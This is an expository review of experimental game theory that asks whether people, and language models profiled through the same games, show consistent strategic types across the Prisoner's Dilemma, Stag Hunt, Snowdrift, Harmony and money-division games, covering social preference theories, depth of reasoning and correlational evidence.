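# Do strategic types stay consistent across games? Human behavioural phenotypes and the profiling of AI systems

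## The games, and what it means to have a type

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have used small games, often with real money at stake, to measure how people cooperate, compete and share. Most experiments use one game at a time. In a smaller number of studies, researchers give the same people several games and sort the players into strategic types, or phenotypes, which are patterns of choice across games that a group of players share. Researchers now do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly because these models increasingly make decisions on people's behalf. In both cases, they hope to find a disposition, a lasting tendency to choose in certain ways, which they can only infer from behaviour.

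Suppose a player cooperates with a stranger in one game and then plays another with different payoffs. What an observer can predict about the player's second choice depends a good deal on how the two games differ.

### Four games from one table

A dyadic game is a game between two players. In the simplest kind, each player picks one of two actions, cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other has picked. Four letters stand for the points that the player earns:

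| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The other player faces the same table. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, who had visitors to a Barcelona festival play many versions of this table, held R at 10 and P at 5 and varied only T and S. With R and P fixed, two comparisons are enough to identify the game. If T is greater than R, defecting pays against someone who cooperates. If S is greater than P, cooperating pays against someone who defects. Two yes-or-no answers make four games:

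| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R = 10, P = 5) | Equilibrium in definite actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | T = 13, S = 2 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | T = 8, S = 2 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | T = 13, S = 7 | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | T = 8, S = 7 | Both cooperate |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (13 rather than 10 if they cooperate, 5 rather than 2 if they defect), yet two defectors get 5 each where two cooperators would get 10. In the Stag Hunt, a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, but cooperating is still risky because a player who cooperates alone earns only 2. In Snowdrift, also known as Hawk-Dove or Chicken, each player would like to defect while the other cooperates, but would rather cooperate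 alone than have both defect. In Harmony, the players' interests don't conflict, so the game is a useful check on whether they have understood the payoff table.

The last column lists Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player switches from mutual defection to cooperation, that player's score drops from 5 points to 2, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, even though both players would earn more by cooperating. Defection is also a dominant strategy in that game, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does, while in Harmony the dominant strategy is cooperation.

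The Stag Hunt and Snowdrift have no dominant strategy, and a player who wants points has to guess. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then earns qR + (1 − q)S on average, and defecting earns qT + (1 − q)P. The two are equal when

q = (P − S) / (R − T − S + P).

For the Stag Hunt in the table, this threshold is 3/5, and cooperating is the better choice only if q is higher. For Snowdrift it is 2/5, and cooperating is the better choice only if q is *lower*. So a player who expects strangers to cooperate has a reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and to defect in Snowdrift. Each game also has a "mixed" equilibrium at its threshold, because if both players cooperate with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing.

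### Games about dividing money

Four other games come up often in this literature. *Economic Games*, a guide for researchers by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021), gives their rules and usual results.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. A player who cares only about money gives nothing. People give about 30% on average, though roughly a third give nothing.

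In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers the responder a share of the sum. The responder can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the smallest one possible. In practice, proposers offer about 40%, and responders reject almost every offer below 10%.

In the trust game, an investor sends some part of a sum to a trustee, and the experimenter usually triples the amount sent. The trustee then returns as much or as little as they like. A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, so an investor who cares only about money and foresees this sends nothing. In experiments, investors send about half the sum and trustees return around 37% of the tripled amount, so on average investors get back only slightly more than they sent.

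In the public goods game, each member of a group of two or more chooses how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number larger than one but smaller than the size of the group, then shares it out equally. With four players and a doubled pot, each euro contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and two euros to the group as a whole. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, but people contribute about 40% of their money. When there are two players and each must contribute everything or nothing, the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma again.

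### Three meanings of consistency

People who disagree about whether players are consistent often mean different things by the word.

In the crudest sense, having a type means taking the same action everywhere, so that someone who cooperates in one game cooperates in all of them. Few psychologists expect anyone to be that consistent. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, compares a party with a queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Nearly everyone talks more at the party, but the most talkative guest would probably also be the most talkative person in the queue.

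Consistency can also mean that players keep the same rank relative to one another across games. Everyone may cooperate less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in Harmony, but the players are still consistent in this sense if those who cooperate most in one also cooperate most in the other. Personality researchers spent much of the twentieth century looking for this kind of consistency by correlating people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. Mischel and Shoda (1995) report in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that the correlations were typically low but not zero.

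Mischel and Shoda proposed that the way a person's behaviour varies from one situation to another may itself be a stable feature of that person, with the form "if A, then she does X, but if B, then she does Y". Their evidence came from a summer camp where observers watched children for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how verbally aggressive each child was, relative to the others, in five kinds of situation. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning and less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. The researchers drew up this profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and the two versions correlated at 0.89. For another child the correlation was 0.49. Two examples do not establish how common such stability is, but they illustrate a kind of consistency that averaging across situations would erase.

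In games, the counterpart of an if-then pattern is a decision rule that fits all the games at once. For example, a player who considers only the worst payoff each action could bring compares S for cooperating with P for defecting, and cooperates whenever S is greater than P. In the four example games, this player cooperates in Harmony and Snowdrift, where S is 7 and P is 5, and defects in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where S is 2 and P is 5. The player seems inconsistent if one only counts actions, because they cooperate in half of the games, but they follow the same rule in all four.

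Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues call players of this sort pessimists. Their optimists consider only the best outcome each action could bring, and so cooperate when R is greater than T, which happens in Harmony and the Stag Hunt. When a population contains both types, consistency of rank disappears as well, because optimists are more cooperative in the Stag Hunt and pessimists are more cooperative in Snowdrift. With equal numbers of each, cooperation in these two games would have a correlation of −1, even though every person was perfectly predictable. A low correlation between two games is therefore weak evidence that people lack stable types, since it may only mean that they have different types.

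One choice in each of four games can produce only 16 patterns, and with a little ingenuity someone could devise a rule to fit any of them afterwards. A rule is useful only if it predicts choices that weren't used to find it. The pessimist's rule does make such predictions. With T at 13, the player should defect when S is 4 and cooperate when S is 6, and changing T to 14 or 15 should make no difference to either choice.

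### What lies behind a single choice

Even a rule that predicts well may not explain why the player follows it. Any choice depends on at least three things: what the player wants, what they expect the other player to do, and whether they understand the game.

Wants come first because they can change what game is being played. The equilibria in the table assume that players care about their own points and nothing else, and game theory itself requires no such thing. Thielmann and colleagues distinguish the outcomes that an experimenter hands out from the player's preferences over them. Consider someone in the Prisoner's Dilemma above who wants the two players' total to be as large as possible. If the other player cooperates, cooperating makes the total 20 and defecting makes it 15; if the other defects, the totals are 15 and 10. For this person cooperation is dominant, and the supposed dilemma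 has turned into Harmony. (Psychologists call the weight that a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own social value orientation.)

Expectations can produce much the same behaviour without generosity. A player who cares only about points and expects strangers to cooperate 70% of the time will cooperate in the example Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns more points on average if that expectation is above 60%. The same player will defect in the example Snowdrift, where it must be below 40%. Together with the dominant choices in the other two games, these choices match the optimist's pattern exactly. A player who expects 30% cooperation will match the pessimist's. An experimenter needs other payoffs to distinguish a calculating player from one who looks only at the best case. In a Stag Hunt with T = 9 and S = 0, the threshold rises to about 83%, so the calculating player who expects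 70% cooperation defects, while the optimist still cooperates because 10 is more than 9.

Beliefs of this kind are easy to change. Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, told players in a Stag Hunt that the other player's level of general trust was "high" or "low". Some labels came from a measurement and others were arbitrary. The label strongly predicted whether players cooperated, and so did what they were told about the label the other player had seen for them. If an arbitrary label can change the choice, a single act of cooperation in a Stag Hunt is rather weak evidence of a player's lasting character.

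Asking players what they expect does not fully solve the problem. *Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that people in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments tend to guess that others will do what they themselves intend to do, so a stated belief may result from the choice rather than cause it. Asking can also change how people play. In an experiment by Croson that the same paper describes, asking for a guess reduced later cooperation by about 30%.

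Thielmann and colleagues suggest a different approach, which is to add a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Either player can withdraw, which gives both a fixed amount between P and R, say 7. Someone who defects in the ordinary game but withdraws in this one probably expected the other player to defect. They infer that such a player did not defect out of selfishness, but this seems to go too far. An entirely selfish player who expected the other to defect would also withdraw, since 7 is better than the 5 from mutual defection. Withdrawal is therefore good evidence of what a player expects, but it doesn't show whether the player is selfish.

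Researchers often assume that participants understand the game they are playing, but in some public goods experiments many did not. *Is intuition really cooperative?* found that only 43.3% of participants who read short instructions could correctly identify both the contribution that was best for themselves and the one that was best for the group. With longer instructions that included numerical examples, the figure fell to 31.8%. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers, which left them nobody to be generous to. Other researchers reply that a proper quiz beforehand removes the problem, and found that only 2.5% to 4% of their subjects misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains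 an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of those studies 74% of subjects got a different comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. The measured rate of confusion evidently depends on how subjects are questioned. A table with two actions is easier to understand than a public goods game, so confusion may well be less common in dyadic games, but it would be rash to assume that there is none.

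### How a language model plays

A language model plays by continuing a text. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, wrote a prompt that described the rules and the four possible outcomes in plain sentences, with the actions labelled A and B. They assigned the labels at random so that a habit of answering "A" would not be mistaken for a habit of cooperating. The model wrote out some reasoning and a choice, and a second model extracted the chosen letter. They also used a model to check the reasoning for wrong arithmetic or misread rules, and had the player try again when it found any.

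Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Cera Palatsi and colleagues set it at 0.8 and ran each game 20 times, which gives a rate of cooperation for each game. That rate is a fairly rough estimate, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

The prompt also mentions a prize of 10 euros per point, but nobody pays it. Experiments pay human players real money partly so that pretending to be kinder than they are reduces their earnings. A model that can predict how a decent person would answer can give that answer without losing any money.

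Cera Palatsi and colleagues observe that each model in effect acts as a single subject, so the spread among its answers over 20 runs is closer to the variation in one person's answers than to the differences between 20 people. An experimenter with one model can check whether it takes the same action in every game, or whether one rule fits all its choices. Checking whether it keeps the same rank across games requires other models to compare it with.

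## What theories of motive predict from one game to the next

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues contrast two kinds of explanation for why a single rule might fit all of a player's choices. Theories of social value orientation and social preferences assume that people want different things, while cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that they differ in how far they think through what others will do. Before testing either kind of theory on someone's choices in several games, a researcher has to work out what it predicts when the payoffs change, and the predictions are often counterintuitive.

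### Weighing another person's payoff

A player who cooperates in a dilemma may be generous, or may just expect the other player to cooperate. Psychologists who measure social value orientation (SVO) avoid this ambiguity with "decomposed" choices, in which the subject divides money between themselves and a stranger. The stranger makes no move, so the subject's expectations shouldn't matter.

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the slider measure, which has six items of this kind. In each, the subject picks a point on a line between two divisions. In one item, they keep any amount from 50 to 100 and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. The six lines connect four divisions, each preferred by a different idealised type. An altruist keeps 50 and gives 100, a prosocial person splits 85 and 85, and an individualist keeps 100 and gives 50.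 A competitor keeps 85 and gives 15, accepting less than the individualist to finish 70 ahead of the other person.

To score the answers, the researcher averages what the subject kept and what they gave over the six items, and turns the two averages into an angle:

SVO angle = arctan[(mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50)]

| Category | Range of angles | Angle of a perfectly consistent member |
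|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | 61.39° |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | −16.26° |

The cut-offs lie halfway between the scores of neighbouring ideal types. In the first test of the slider, which also used two older measures, about 59% of subjects were classified as prosocial on average and 35% as individualistic.

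The angle is a coarse measure of motive. Someone who maximises their own payoff plus w times the other person's always chooses one end of each line, and switches ends only when w passes certain values. None of these values lies between 0 and about 0.41, so everyone in that range gives the same six answers and scores 7.82°. That was the most common score in the sample, and Murphy and colleagues describe it as perfectly individualistic. But the score doesn't distinguish a person with w = 0.3, who would pay one euro to give a stranger four, from a person with w = 0.01, who would not.

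The angle also does not distinguish between two prosocial motives, wanting an equal division and wanting the largest total. Someone who always picks the most equal division scores 37.48°, which falls within the range of 37.09° to 52.91° possible for someone who maximises the total. Murphy and colleagues therefore added nine optional items, and in six of them the most equal division does not have the largest total. The 79 subjects who were consistently prosocial split almost evenly between the two motives.

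When 46 students took the test twice, a week apart, their angles correlated at 0.915 and 41 of them stayed in the same category. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) reports on 495 Dutch people who took the test monthly for six months. Scores from the first and last months correlated at 0.66, and scores from neighbouring months at 0.75 to 0.84. The researchers had excluded about 14% of responses as inconsistent, which probably raised these correlations. They advise against using the categories, because a small change in angle can move someone from one category to another.

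They had subjects divide hypothetical money, and they cite an experiment by Reyna and colleagues in which the retest correlation was 0.75 for students who weren't paid according to their choices and 0.35 for students who were. But the paid group had only 62 members, and the original 46 students also had a chance of real payment, so it's too early to conclude that people's generosity is consistent only when no real money is at stake.

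A stable score need not predict much. Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people take the test and then play one anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma, and the angle correlated with cooperation at 0.239, which means that it accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. Part of the reason may be that the Prisoner's Dilemma brings back the expectations that the slider removes. (Researchers have also tried giving language models an orientation in the prompt, as Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, did.)

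### Disliking inequality

A single weight w can't describe someone who is generous to people who have less and resentful of people who have more. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, use two parameters instead. If player i receives x<sub>i</sub> and player j receives x<sub>j</sub>, then player i's utility is

U<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> − α · max(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β · max(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>, 0)

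where α measures how much the player dislikes being behind and β how much they dislike being ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. With β = 0.5, a player who is ahead doesn't mind whether they keep a dollar or hand it over. With α = 4, a player who is behind would give up a dollar to make the other lose 1.25. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, and that it lies between 0 and 1. The lower limit excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but argue that they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games in question.

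Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people look fair in some experiments and ruthless in others. They used offers and rejections in ultimatum games to estimate how α and β vary in the population, then applied the same estimates to other games. They estimated that about 40% of people have β above 0.5. In a four-person public goods game with a doubled pot, the model allows contributions in equilibrium only if all four members have β above 0.5, which should happen in 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of groups. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round.

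If players can pay to punish one another afterwards, the prediction changes, because one member who cares enough about inequality can make a credible threat to punish. The model then allows full cooperation in about 61% of groups. Fehr and Schmidt compare this with an experiment in which roughly 80% of players contributed everything. They call their test crude, and it compares populations, not individuals. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had the same people play four games and found that the model predicted aggregate behaviour better than individual behaviour.

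### The same motive in two games

The two theories can be compared in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Let R = 10, P = 5, T = 12 and S = 2, and suppose first that a player adds w times the other's payoff to their own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 10 + 10w and defecting is worth 12 + 2w, so the player cooperates if w is above 0.25. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 2 + 12w and defecting is worth 5 + 5w, so the player cooperates if w is above 3/7.

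A Fehr–Schmidt player facing a cooperator gets 10 with no inequality by cooperating. Defecting gives 12 but puts the player 10 points ahead, so it is worth 12 − 10β, and the player cooperates if β is above 0.2. Against a defector, the player defects whatever the parameters, because by cooperating they would earn 3 points less and end up 10 points behind.

Raising S from 2 to 8, with everything else unchanged, turns the game into Snowdrift:

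| Player | Other's action | Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma (S = 2) if | Cooperates in Snowdrift (S = 8) if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds w times the other's payoff | Cooperates | w > 0.25 | w > 1 |
| Adds w times the other's payoff | Defects | w > 3/7 | w > −3/7 |
| Fehr–Schmidt | Cooperates | β > 0.2 | β > 0.5 |
| Fehr–Schmidt | Defects | never | α < 0.75 |

In Snowdrift, only someone who values the other player's points more than their own will cooperate with a cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator gains the defector 2 points in both games, but the other player loses only 2 points in Snowdrift, compared with 8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A person with w = 0.5 should therefore cooperate with a known cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defect against them in Snowdrift. Many inequity-averse people should do the same, since Fehr and Schmidt estimate that about 30% of the population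 has a β between 0.235 and 0.5.

When players move at the same time, their choices also depend on what they expect the other player to do. A player with w = 0.3 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they think the chance of the other cooperating is above about 69%, and in Snowdrift if they think it is below about 78%. So the same player, with the same values, defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates in Snowdrift if they expect 50% cooperation, cooperates in both if they expect 75%, and cooperates only in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they expect 90%.

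Suppose one person has w = 0.3 and expects 90% cooperation, while another is entirely selfish and expects 50%. The selfish player defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as always, but cooperates in Snowdrift because cooperating earns 9 points on average instead of 8.5. Each player cooperates in one of the two games, so sorting them by their rate of cooperation would put them in the same type.

This makes raw cooperation rates a poor test of whether someone has a fixed motive. As the example shows, a person with a fixed w can behave differently when the incentives change. Such behaviour therefore need not challenge the idea that social values drive people's choices, although Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues suggest that it would do so directly. A fixed w makes behaviour depend on the incentives in a particular way, and choices that imply clearly different values of w for the same person in different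 games would count against it.

### Depth of reasoning

Theories of reasoning depth do not model players' values. In the simplest version, level-k, a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) changes one assumption, so that "step-k" players think they face a mixture of everyone below them, in the correct proportions, instead of only the level immediately below.

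In the standard illustration, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. In the cognitive hierarchy version, a step-2 player allows for some random guessers and picks about 27. Real groups average between 20 and 35 on their first attempt. Camerer and colleagues assumed that the number of steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution, and found that an average of about 1.5 fits data from many different games. At that average, about 22% of players take no steps at all.

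In dyadic games, depth of reasoning matters less than one might expect. Players who reason at least one step all choose the dominant action in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Harmony. They also all make the same choice in the Stag Hunt. A step-1 player assumes the other player is equally likely to choose either action and picks the better response, and players at higher steps then choose the same action.

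Only Snowdrift is different. With T = 12 and S = 8, a step-1 player cooperates. A step-2 player expects mostly cooperation and so defects. A step-3 player expects somewhat more defection and so cooperates. The choice changes with each step, so more thought doesn't consistently increase or decrease cooperation.

Depth of reasoning therefore can't explain much cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The only cooperators are step-0 players who happen to pick that action, so if players averaged 1.5 steps, about 11% would cooperate.

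People also may not have a fixed depth of reasoning. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, gave subjects four games that rewarded slightly undercutting the other player and six in which two players guessed numbers. Subjects' levels of reasoning were moderately consistent within the undercutting games and not at all consistent within the guessing games. Their levels in the two families of games were uncorrelated, and someone who ranked above another player in one family was no more likely to do so in the other. Quizzes meant to measure strategic ability also mostly failed to predict levels.

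Georganas and colleagues suggest that best-reply reasoning is one of many rules of thumb players have, and that only some games trigger it. The guessing games support this. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that one guess was best whatever the other player did, very few subjects chose it. Another complication is that a level is a belief about how deeply other people reason, so a skilled player who expects a careless opponent has good reason to play like a beginner.

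### Reasoning as a team

Neither generosity nor fairness can explain how people play one very simple game. Two players each choose High or Low. If both choose High they get 2 each, if both choose Low they get 1 each, and if they differ they get nothing. Nearly everyone chooses High, yet Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, point out that standard game theory gives no reason to. Both choosing Low is an equilibrium, just as both choosing High is. High is the best choice only if the other player chooses it, and the other player is in the same position.

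Caring about the other player doesn't help, because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell. Adding w times the other's payoff to one's own multiplies every payoff by 1 + w, which leaves the problem unchanged. Inequity aversion has no effect either, because the payoffs are never unequal. Colman and Gold's solution is that players sometimes ask "What do we want?" instead of "What do I want?". They look for the outcome that is best for the pair, then do their part in it.

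A cognitive hierarchy model also predicts High, because High is the better choice against an opponent who picks at random. Colman and Gold call this argument fallacious for rational players, because an opponent who could follow it would always choose High rather than pick at random. They are right about ideally rational players, but Camerer and colleagues assume that real players make this kind of mistake.

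Colman and Gold discuss a Stag Hunt that separates the two accounts, with R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0. Against a player who chooses by coin toss, cooperating earns 4.5 on average and defecting earns 7.5, so everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning defects. A selfish player should cooperate only if they think the other player is more than 7/8 likely to cooperate. For someone who values the other's points as highly as their own, the threshold is 3/8. A player who reasons as one of a team, and believes the other does too, cooperates because 9 each is the best the pair can do.

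In the Snowdrift example, mutual cooperation gives a total of 20 points, but so does one player cooperating while the other defects. If the team cares only about the total, it has no unique best outcome, and Colman and Gold accept that team reasoning may not be feasible in such cases.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether team reasoning is a separate theory. Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, argues that it amounts to a particular payoff transformation. Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that such a transformation only imitates team reasoning, because the essential change is in who chooses. He also proves that a simple payoff transformation can imitate any theory that predicts players' choices. This matters for the study of types because a researcher who may adjust the payoffs afresh for each game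 can find motives that fit any behaviour, which makes the fit worthless as evidence. Requiring the same w, or the same α and β, in every game makes these theories testable.

### Telling the explanations apart

One way to isolate values is to let the player see the other's move before choosing. Neither expectations nor depth should then matter, so if two people who understand the game still choose differently, they probably want different things. Their replies can also show what each wants. After a defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player with w = 0.5 cooperates and an inequity-averse player doesn't. After a defection in Snowdrift, a player with α above 0.75 also defects, accepting 5 points instead of 8. The evidence would be stronger still if a weight estimated from such replies, or from divisions of money, predicted the same person's choices under new payoffs.

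Researchers could test whether beliefs drive behaviour by changing what players expect while leaving the payoffs alone. Selfish players who learn that strangers cooperate more often than they thought should cooperate more in the Stag Hunt and less in Snowdrift. A general increase in goodwill would be unlikely to raise cooperation in one game and lower it in the other. If differences between people disappear once everyone knows the other player's move, those differences came from beliefs or depth of reasoning.

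Depth of reasoning is the better explanation when people differ in Snowdrift or in guessing games but agree wherever one action is dominant. If depth is the cause, their choices should also depend on how clever they think the opponent is. Georganas and colleagues tested this by matching subjects with whoever had scored highest or lowest on the quizzes. Some subjects played differently against the stronger opponent, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted which subjects would.

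A more direct method is to measure values and beliefs in the same game as the choice. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) gave 100 people eight games with three actions each. For each game, the subjects ranked the possible pairs of payoffs from best to worst and estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each action. They then chose their own action with their rankings and estimates still on the screen.

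Only 54% of the choices were best replies to the subjects' stated beliefs, assuming subjects cared just about their own money. Using their rankings instead raised the figure to 57% overall. For the inequity-averse subjects it rose from 54% to 61%, so the rankings helped explain their choices. Random choice would have given about 33%.

A ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another, which may account for some of the misses. Even so, people often don't act on the wants and expectations they have just written down, and no theory of motive is likely to predict every choice. Alempaki and colleagues also found that people chose the wrong action less often when it would lose them more. Games should therefore reveal more about a player's motive when the rival theories disagree by many points than when they disagree by a fraction of a point.

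## How strongly one person's choices correlate across games

Researchers can test whether people are consistent across games without first settling on a theory of motive. The simplest way is to have the same people play several games and check whether they are consistent in rank, meaning that those who give most in one game also give most in the others.

### The cooperative phenotype

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand ran the best-known study of this kind, *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014). They recruited over 1,400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the central comparison, 576 people played a dictator game, both roles of a trust game and a public goods game, once each, along with several games in which they could punish someone. Those who were generous in one of the four cooperation decisions tended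 to be generous in the others. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, the cooperation decisions fell on one factor and punishment on another. Some people played again after an average of 124 days, and those who had cooperated before still tended to cooperate more.

The researchers named the first factor the cooperative phenotype, a general and lasting inclination to accept a personal loss to benefit others. They argued that all the cooperation decisions have a substantial influence in common, while accepting that beliefs about other players, or a taste for equality or reciprocity, affect choices in some of these games and not others.

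Other researchers have since found the same pattern, though often with small correlations. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, analysed data from more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. That total somewhat overstates the evidence, because only 605 of the 5,244 Norwegians who played the dictator game also played the public goods game. Choices in the two games correlated at 0.22 among those 605, 0.31 among 582 Americans, 0.13 among 320 Austrians and 0.12 among 199 Swedes. The Americans were adults answering online and the others were students in a laboratory, so nationality may not explain the difference. Norwegians' choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma correlated at 0.13 with their public goods contributions and at only 0.05 with what they gave in the dictator game.

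For *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023) had 991 people in New Zealand play eight games. Most pairs of cooperative decisions correlated, with coefficients between 0.08 and 0.29. The games were much like the American set, with two Stag Hunts added, and decisions still divided into cooperation and punishment.

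In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023) changed more of the design. They brought 176 people together in person, offered more than 20 times the American stakes, and presented ten decisions as everyday stories. The Prisoner's Dilemma became two cyclists taking turns in the wind, and Snowdrift became two students sharing the work on a report. Seven of the ten decisions mostly correlated with one another: generosity, fair offers, trust, trustworthiness, sharing work, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and coordination. The pattern held despite all these changes, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one set of instructions.

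Their Stag Hunt did not fit the pattern, because choices in it correlated positively only with choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two peach sellers each chose a price, and the cooperative choice was to charge the high price and risk being undercut. A selfish player who was confident enough that the other seller would charge the high price would do so too, so there was no strong reason to expect generous players to choose it more often.

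### Why punishment stands apart

In most of these studies, people who give more don't also punish more, which suggests that giving and punishing don't come from a single generous disposition. Theorists often count costly punishment as a cooperative act, because the punisher pays to uphold a rule that benefits others. Claessens and colleagues found that punishment decisions correlated with one another at 0.11 to 0.49, but their correlations with cooperative decisions were mostly negative or too small to distinguish from zero. Rostovtseva and colleagues likewise found that people who demanded a large share in the ultimatum game were more inclined to punish, but not more generous.

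In the Norwegian data, punishment also had little correlation with behaviour in the three ordinary cooperation games (0.04 to 0.05). This evidence is limited because punishing cost nothing and some of the comparisons involved as few as 95 people. Punishment did correlate with giving within the punishment game itself (0.27), where the player who gave the least of the three could lose money. Reigstad and colleagues suggest that people who punish expect others to punish too, and give more to avoid being punished.

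Punishers may simply want to end up with more points than their partner. In the New Zealand games that allowed punishment, each point a player spent took five from the partner, so the player gained four points relative to the partner. Claessens and colleagues found that people who favoured hierarchy between social groups punished somewhat more, and that they punished cooperators as well as defectors, which does not uphold a norm of cooperation.

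But the separation isn't absolute. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, had 170 people watch a dictator divide money with someone else, and let them pay to punish the dictator. The amount they spent correlated at 0.32 with how much they gave as dictators. In another group, paying to compensate the victim correlated with giving at 0.42. Of the 88 people who punished, only 13 had been stingy dictators. A bystander has no injury to avenge, which might explain why punishment is more closely linked to generosity here than in games where the victim punishes. It can't be the whole explanation, because the New Zealand games included a bystander too.

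### What noise does to a correlation

Most of the correlations above are between single decisions, which are poor measurements. Someone who gives a stranger three euros today might give four tomorrow for no particular reason. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people rather than from this kind of random variation.

Accidents make scores more spread out. If the accidents in two games are independent, they do not make the scores vary together. A correlation divides how much two scores vary together by how spread out each one is, so noise always pulls it towards zero:

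observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If the true correlation between two dispositions is 0.6 and each game measures one of them with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3.

McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, had 276 people make three decisions six times each, with varying stakes: giving money in a dictator game, sending money in a trust game and returning it. People's first decisions in the three correlated at 0.37 on average. The repetition let the researchers estimate the noise between rounds, and after they removed it with a statistical model, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.63.

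The formula accounts for nearly all of that difference. The reported consistency over six rounds implies that a single round has a reliability of about 0.63 to 0.76. If both measures have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.55 should appear as 0.385, close to the observed value.

When games have only two actions, the correlation also depends on how often people cooperate in each. Suppose 90% of people cooperate in Harmony and 40% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that everyone who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma also cooperates in Harmony. People's ranks are then as consistent as they can be, yet the correlation is only 0.27, because most people who cooperate in Harmony defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A low correlation between two such games may therefore reflect different cooperation rates more than inconsistency in individual people.

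Noise can't explain every low figure, though. Reigstad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between the dictator game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the true correlation were 0.5, the two reliabilities would have to multiply to 0.01 for noise to reduce it that far. Measurements that unreliable would hardly correlate with anything, but both of these games correlated with others.

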